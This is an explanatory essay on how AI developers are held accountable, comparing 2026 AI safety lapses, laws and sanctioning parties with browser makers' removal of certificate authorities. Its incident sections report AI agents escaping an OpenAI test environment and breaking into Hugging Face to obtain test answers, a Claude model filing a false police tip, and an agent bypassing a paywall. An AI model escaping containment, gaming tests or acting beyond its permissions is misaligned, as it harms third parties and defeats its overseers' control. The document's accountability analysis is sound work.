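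In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The tip ended up marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had good reason to be angry, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had ever promised to report such an event within a set time. Certificate authorities, by contrast, have common rules to follow when they discover that they have wrongly issued a certificate.

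### Filters that were off for 11 months

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced extra protections with its Claude Opus 4 model to make it harder to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's August 2026 risk report disclosed a large gap in these protections that lasted 11 months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had switched off its bioweapon classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

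Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its previous risk report in February, so it revised its earlier rating of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's commentary on ai.rud.is, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade and notes that the new rating was still no worse than "low".

A filter is either on or off, so the facts of this case are hard to dispute. Whether Anthropic broke a commitment is less certain, because that depends on whether its policy required the filters for contractors as well as customers. The disclosure also doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon. But the error affected a published safety rating for months, and an outsider would have had almost no chance of finding it. The only known consequence was that Anthropic gave itself a new rating.

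### A dispute over the meaning of a framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, provides for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

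According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself require the safeguards. But the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intention in the safety report it released with the model.

The two sides disagreed more about what a sentence meant than about what OpenAI had done. WoSign was in a weaker position over its backdated certificates, because it could offer an excuse for the gap between its own dates and those on the SCTs but couldn't deny the gap.

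OpenAI may have been right about the intended meaning of its framework. But OpenAI wrote the rule, explained it on the day it mattered, and then judged that it had complied. A CA cannot settle the meaning of the Baseline Requirements in this way, because they belong to the CA/Browser Forum and browser makers apply their own reading. An AI developer's interpretation would be more convincing if the developer published it before knowing which model the rule would affect. It is unclear whether California's attorney general ever examined the complaint.

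### Thresholds that changed between reports

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds of capability or progress at which the company should reconsider its precautions. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company changed several parts of the policy between its first two risk reports, including the thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also revised which dates the reports cover, what it may redact and how it reviews them.

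A developer can openly change a commitment without breaching it, and may have good reason to if the first definition turns out to be vague or impossible to measure. The change still makes the developer harder to hold to account, because its conduct may satisfy the new version but not the old one. Anyone judging a decision from June 2026 therefore needs the policy as it stood then. An append-only log would at least keep both versions, with dates.

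Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new research threshold, which took effect in July. Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

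Both conditions require a lot of judgement. Researchers have to choose an earlier period for comparison, find a measure of overall progress and estimate how much of the change AI caused. Anthropic can also reach the threshold based on a forecast, because the wording includes "or expects".

### How much was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said that the pace had not yet doubled. METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite about this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures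 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of mid-July. But it found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and it thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

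The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. It was misleading because a reader would have thought the threshold was still some way off, while Anthropic privately considered it plausible that the threshold had been passed. METR's criticism is convincing on this point, whether or not the true figure was above two.

Nobody knows precisely how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026. METR estimated the rate in a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9,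 and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

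An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had even tighter terms. It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't use the veto or redact anything. The arrangement resembles audits of certificate authorities (CAs), in which the audited company helps decide what the auditor sees. However, METR has been more willing than most CA auditors to publish its disagreements.

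METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence. In summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey responses can prove this kind of error, which makes it similar to a false date on a certificate. METR expected Anthropic to update the report.

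Anthropic had written in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic filed a second amendment saying that it had met the threshold, based on expected models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's whole research effort.

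METR may have hastened the decision, but it is hard to be sure, because Anthropic had already warned that the threshold was close, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons not to understate a risk. It is also unclear how much the decision changed how Anthropic develops AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious consequence so far followed an attack by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

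Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but had not followed its own policies. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, until Hugging Face contacted it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

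Another allegation concerns how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. That is about a third, if both figures count the same kind of event. They may not, because a developer has to decide which mishaps amount to a loss of control. Google and Symantec similarly disputed whether there were 30,000 bad certificates or 127. Outsiders could look up those certificates, but the state has to ask OpenAI for the full list of incidents. According to the attorney general, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

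OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Symantec had made much the same complaint in 2017. Pusateri also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the attorney general. In August, the company had called for a stronger version of SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought tighter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

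Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Bonta relied instead on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He is asking the court to make OpenAI change its conduct, surrender the profits from it, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

In the same month, four campaign groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, the false tip in Philadelphia and an incident in which an AI agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

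### How often did anything beyond criticism follow?

The table compares the six main cases from 2026.

| Case | Kind of shortfall | Who found it | Developer's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth hacking incident | Late record | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | Its first search had missed some transcripts | A much larger search |
| Unintended actions, including the Philadelphia tip | Late record | Anthropic | Minimal real-world impact | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its evaluations, and campaign groups cited the tip in a lawsuit |
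| Bioweapon filters off for 11 months | Probably a missed commitment | Anthropic | It disclosed the gap | Anthropic revised its own risk rating |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Alleged missed commitment | The Midas Project | The group had misread an ambiguous rule | No known penalty |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research | Misleading statement, under a recently rewritten threshold | METR | Many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own | Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold |
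| Hugging Face attack and other losses of control | Alleged missed commitment and inaccurate statements | Hugging Face, then California | The state had singled it out for an industry-wide problem | A state lawsuit, and campaign groups cited the attack in another |

Five of the six cases had consequences beyond criticism, but in four of those five the developer chose most of the consequences itself. The Hugging Face attack, which harmed another company, is the only case in which a public authority is known to have acted. Both lawsuits were less than a month old in early December 2026. None of the six cases is known to have led to a fine, a court order or a restriction on selling a model.

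These six cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the industry. Four concern Anthropic, which publishes a risk report every three to six months and has let METR examine some of its internal evidence. Outsiders could find fewer shortfalls at a developer that published less.

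## Who could withdraw trust from an AI developer?

A certificate is useless unless browsers accept it. An AI model doesn't depend on another company's acceptance in this way, because people can use ChatGPT or Claude through the developer's own website, app or programming interface. Anyone who wants to penalise an AI developer therefore needs another source of leverage.

Browser makers had four advantages over certificate authorities (CAs). They stood between the CA and every visitor to its customers' websites. They could act within one software release, as Mozilla did when it shipped a Firefox without DigiNotar's root about a day after hearing of the fraud. There were only a few browser makers, and a website has to work in all the main browsers, so one strict browser maker could put a CA out of business. They could also publish their evidence, because certificates are public files that anyone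 can check. The table compares other possible sanctioning parties on the same four points.

| | Stands between the developer and its users? | Can act within weeks? | Few enough for one refusal to matter? | Can publish its evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State attorneys general** | No, but a court could order changes | Rarely | Yes | In court filings, though incident reports are confidential |
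| **European Commission** | Yes, within the EU | Perhaps, but untested | Yes | Partly |
| **US executive** | In practice, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it has published little |
| **Cloud providers** | Yes, if the developer rents its computers | Yes | Partly, since a rival may take the customer | Seldom, since contracts are private |
| **App stores** | Only for phone apps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Large customers** | Only for their own staff | Depends on the contract | No, except for governments | Seldom |
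| **Insurers** | No | Usually at renewal | No | Seldom |
| **Investors** | No | Yes, if they can sell their shares | No | Mostly what the company discloses |
| **Outside evaluators** | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the developer's terms allow it |

Only the US government has all four advantages, though it has made little use of the fourth. In principle, the European Commission ranks second, but its powers are new and untested.

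### Duties and fines under three laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

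A developer breaks California law if it fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not give the state power to suspend a model.

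SB 53 has other gaps. It penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks but lets them weaken those frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or hurt, or if it results in a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This narrow definition is probably why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law.

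New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

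Like a licence requirement, one part of the RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement mostly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the fine for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and the office must first hold a hearing. This is closer to a company register than to a root program, because a developer doesn't have to show that it is safe in order to stay on the list.

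The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

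| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power over the model** | None | None, apart from the filing rule | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
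| **Known enforcement by early December 2026** | None under this law | Not yet in force | Formal requests for information |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation would be 0.01% of revenue, or less than an hour's sales. The European maximum would be $300 million. An attorney general could allege many violations at once, but would need 300 at the full rate to match the European figure.

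### Enforcement so far

The Commission has started by requesting information from providers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports letters to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright, but dates them to 1 September, so there may have been more than one batch.

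After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the European Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could demand that developers reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is not known to have restricted or fined anyone so far.

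It is doubtful that the Commission could act quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The Commission also depends on others for information about incidents. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The report also describes three new complaint channels, for the public, for companies that build on somebody else's model, and for whistleblowers. These could matter more than the size of the unit, because the case against WoSign started with a message from GitHub and Symantec's second inquiry started with a post by Andrew Ayer.

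A European restriction would also cover only the European market, so a developer could still sell elsewhere. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that has never been on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General.

California sued OpenAI under older laws four months after the attack. The state had served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Four months is quick for a lawsuit but slow compared with a browser update, and a judgment may take years. The strongest remedy Attorney General Bonta has requested is a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter far more to the company than a fine.

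The state can also obtain evidence that browser makers could not. Mozilla could only ask Symantec for its records and threaten removal, whereas California can go to a judge if OpenAI ignores a subpoena. The public knows about OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control because of this investigation. But the reports developers file under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals. New York will do much the same from 2028. So the state may hold a record of a serious failure that outsiders cannot see unless somebody sues.

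Other states can bring similar cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Congress has not passed a comprehensive law. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A single violation that lasted a year would cost up to $91 million, much closer to the European scale.

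### The American pre-release framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and a voluntary arrangement under which developers would let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The order left officials to decide which models were covered, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Under a clause quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

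By October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had concluded that the government was running a licensing system anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, concentrates on what outsiders still don't know about it. The case for calling it a licence is set out more fully in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It depends on the order of events:

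1. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
2. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only. It said that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were.
3. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a full launch.
4. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it.

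Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But the government was setting the standard, approving the early users and choosing the release date, which together are most of what a licensing authority does.

The argument relies on OpenAI having had little real choice. OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's products off the market, though it might have agreed to wait even if that hadn't happened. It also made its reluctance public, in a statement quoted by the risk analysis company RANE (2026), saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Writers with different politics reached the same conclusion as Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary approval system from the start and treated GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) was more cautious,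 but raised the possibility that officials would use early access to extract concessions.

Just Security, another legal site, objects that the president cannot create a compulsory permit without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. This is probably right about a formal permit, but courts offer less protection against an informal request. A court can intervene only if a developer refuses and sues, and a developer that wants to release its model next month would rather cooperate. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July, but the evidence comes from two companies in a single summer, and nobody has tested what would happen to a developer that refused.

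Mozilla and the American administration differ most in what they have published. Mozilla published its accusations against Symantec and WoSign, and corrected or dropped the weak ones. The American framework allows nothing similar. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

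Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of a model's hacking skills could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test, whereas publishing a misissued certificate harms nobody. But this only justifies keeping the test secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their test questions classified and publish a simpler threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish the date and outcome of each decision, with a short reason.

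When a government doesn't give its reasons, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the news site Transformer suspects that the action against Anthropic owed more to the company's quarrel with the government over military uses of Claude than to fear of the model. Conner imagines an administration giving only one political party early access to a new model. Neither offers proof that such things have happened, but a public case file would let the government answer them. Google could answer similar suspicions over Symantec largely because the evidence was public.

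The framework also measures only what a model can do before release, and isn't designed to punish broken promises. A developer whose model passed the test could leave its bioweapon filters off for 11 months without triggering the framework, unless officials chose to use their influence for that as well. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Congress could perhaps also overrule the president's decision. That would fix the worst problem, though Congress would still have to decide whether a broken commitment justifies using that power.

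### What private companies can refuse

Cloud providers have more power over an AI developer than any other private party. A developer that rents its computers cannot train or run its models without them, and a provider can cut off a customer in hours. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because Parler had failed to remove violent posts as Amazon's terms required. Parler went offline at once, and a judge declined to order Amazon to take it back. Parler returned about a month later with a different host, but a large AI developer would find it harder to move because few companies have enough of the right chips to spare.

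Amazon's terms also forbid customers to break into other people's computer systems. If a developer's agents launched an attack from Amazon's servers, Amazon would probably have grounds to suspend it. But terms like these cover what customers do with the servers, not whether an AI developer keeps to its safety framework, so a late risk report or a missing safeguard wouldn't breach them.

Cloud providers also have strong reasons not to act. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so each would damage its own investment by cutting that developer off. Google also sells competing models, and would have trouble convincing anyone that it had cut off a rival purely for safety reasons. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so other cloud providers could not penalise them in this way.

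Removal from an app store would embarrass an AI developer and cost it some sales, but it wouldn't cut the developer off from its users. App stores do resemble browsers in some ways. Apple and Google together control how most people install apps on their phones, and either could remove a chatbot in a day. But users could still open the same chatbot in a web browser, and business customers mostly connect through programming interfaces that don't involve an app store.

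Large customers can stop buying or write conditions into their contracts, but those conditions may work against safety. In the best-known recent case, Anthropic wanted safeguards on how the US military could use Claude, and the Defense Department has fought since February to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A big customer can punish a developer, and competitors will take the business, but in this case the customer was objecting to a safeguard. Browser makers were better placed to act for the public because the people they had to keep happy were the same people a bad certificate would harm.

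Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear power that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk overall, not just by whether they meet the minimum rules. Operators who documented their safety work could expect lower liability and easier access to insurance and finance. Nuclear operators must carry insurance, but none of the three AI laws above requires it, so an AI developer that loses its cover can keep operating without it.

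Some insurers have begun to adapt their policies to AI, though so far this affects businesses that use AI more than the developers of the largest models. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions give nobody a reason to be careful, because they treat safe and unsafe developers alike. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead ties its insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. Access to this insurance depends on safety conduct, but a business that fails the audit can still sell its agent without the insurance.

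Insurers would have more influence if developers often lost lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can already count against a company in an American court, because judges ask what precautions were reasonable and not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a victim could argue that a developer was negligent because it skipped a precaution in its own framework. Victims cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but neither law prevents an ordinary negligence claim.

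Investors can refuse to put in more money, which matters because AI developers spend it so quickly. However, they know little beyond what the company tells them, and many hope to profit from fast growth. Their best protection is the law against misleading investors, which may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to declare in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold.

Outside evaluators such as METR can refuse to endorse a developer's claims, or publish a disagreement. SB 53 makes a refusal slightly more visible, because the largest developers must state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. It requires no minimum involvement, so a developer can truthfully report that nobody was involved. An evaluator that criticises too freely may also lose access to the next model. METR can supply evidence for a penalty but relies on others to impose it,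 so its position is closer to that of the auditors who examined Symantec than to that of Google or Mozilla.

### Why rivals cannot easily act together

If no single company has enough power, several might agree to refuse to do business with a developer that breaks its commitments. Antitrust law makes this risky. In the United States, a company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers and suppliers, but a court may treat an agreement among competitors to shut somebody out as an illegal boycott.

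Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on its members bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A group of AI developers that punished a rival for moving too fast would face a similar question about whether safety concerns could justify restricting competition.

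Browser makers mostly avoided antitrust problems by agreeing on rules together but deciding on penalties separately. The CA/Browser Forum reads out an antitrust statement at its meetings, and Apple, Mozilla and Google each chose a different penalty for WoSign. It also helped that Mozilla and Apple did not sell certificates to the public, so they gained no customers by removing a certificate authority. The leading AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, so each would gain if another had to withdraw a model.

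AI developers are already being sued over much less than joint penalties. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, and the claim looks weak if the subscribers have no other evidence. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, so lawyers at all four companies now have a reason to discourage joint statements about safety, let alone joint penalties.

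Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

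Antitrust guidance is probably enough for most of what an AI safety log would need. Regulators could confirm that developers may share incident reports and agree on a common format for their records, provided that each developer decides for itself whom to do business with. A full antitrust exemption would also protect joint penalties, but it would let the biggest developers shut out a smaller competitor and justify it as a safety measure.

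## Are the leading AI developers too big to distrust?

"Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market" (2014) concluded that browser makers could not withdraw trust from the largest CAs, which it called "too big to fail" (quoted in Schneier, 2014, *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*). Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo had issued about three-quarters of the certificates on the public web. If a browser maker rejected one of these CAs overnight, visitors would see warnings on a large share of websites and would have to either ignore them or give up the sites.

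The researchers thought that size also helped the big CAs win customers. Website owners could not tell how secure a CA was, and choosing carefully gave them little protection anyway, so it made sense to pay more for a CA that browsers were unlikely to drop. News of break-ins at CAs could even help the market leaders, although some of them had been broken into themselves.

Symantec's removal refuted the researchers' main conclusion. But they were right that sudden removal would be too disruptive, and Google ruled it out for the same reason. Firefox dropped DigiNotar about a day after Mozilla heard of the fraud, whereas part of Symantec's old system kept working in Chrome for 19 months after Google's first proposal. Symantec's customers also got better treatment, so website owners who had picked it for its size had made a reasonable choice. Google gave Symantec's customers almost nine months'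 notice of the first deadline, but gave some StartCom customers only about three.

Four conditions made Symantec's removal affordable:

1. Other CAs sold certificates that worked just as well, and some gave them away.
2. Browser makers could phase the removal by date, starting with the certificates that outsiders could not inspect.
3. Google and Mozilla kept to nearly the same timetable, so website owners could not blame the trouble on one browser.
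4. DigiCert bought the business and replaced the customers' certificates.

None of these conditions depends directly on market share. A much smaller company could be harder to remove than Symantec if nobody else could do its work.

### Finding another model

One valid certificate does the same job as another, so visitors notice nothing when a website changes its CA. AI models are less interchangeable. Two models with the same test score may respond differently to the same instructions, so a company that has built software around one has to retest all of it before switching to the other.

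PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but says switching costs do not fade in the same way. It credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54% of coding work in large companies, and notes that customers have built the tool into the systems that test their software and check it against legal and company rules. If so, an order against Anthropic would be expensive for those customers even if a competitor's model were just as good.

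Anthropic's later results suggest that its customers are a little freer than that. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That was slow growth for Anthropic, and he blames it partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he mentions that some people blame the season. If he is right, customers take new work to a competitor when its model improves. A ban would also force them to replace systems they had already built, which is much harder.

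Customers can reduce this cost in advance by using several suppliers. Earl Killian, a reader of Schneier's blog, suggested in 2014 that websites get their certificates from three or four CAs, so that no single failure could take a site offline. An AI customer can likewise test a second developer's model and keep it ready. But customers would have to keep paying for a second model they may never need, so many probably won't bother. Even the Pentagon had not prepared one for its classified work. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a Pentagon official on the "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how dependent they might be on a single software provider.

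A large developer's customers may also be unable to switch to a competitor at first. DigiCert could issue millions of new certificates at little cost, but an AI developer needs chips for every customer it serves. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. If Anthropic had to stop serving its customers next week, competitors might not have enough capacity for all of them. Competitors could eventually rent the chips Anthropic no longer used, though they might have to adapt their software first. Size itself matters in this one way, because competitors could absorb a small developer's customers much more easily.

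### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The best evidence on how hard it is to switch AI developers comes from a dispute in which the developer was defending its safeguards. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to insist that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 26 February Anthropic gave its final refusal to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

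The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Ma (2026) reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to work in classified settings. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government had previously used the label "supply-chain risk" against foreign technology firms, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing Claude.

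Many people in the Pentagon thought this was unrealistic or unwise. Air Force Times (2026) described the obstacles in March:

- Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.
- Palantir, a software company, would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, because it relied on workflows built with Claude Code.
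- Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.
- Others were deliberately slow. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle.

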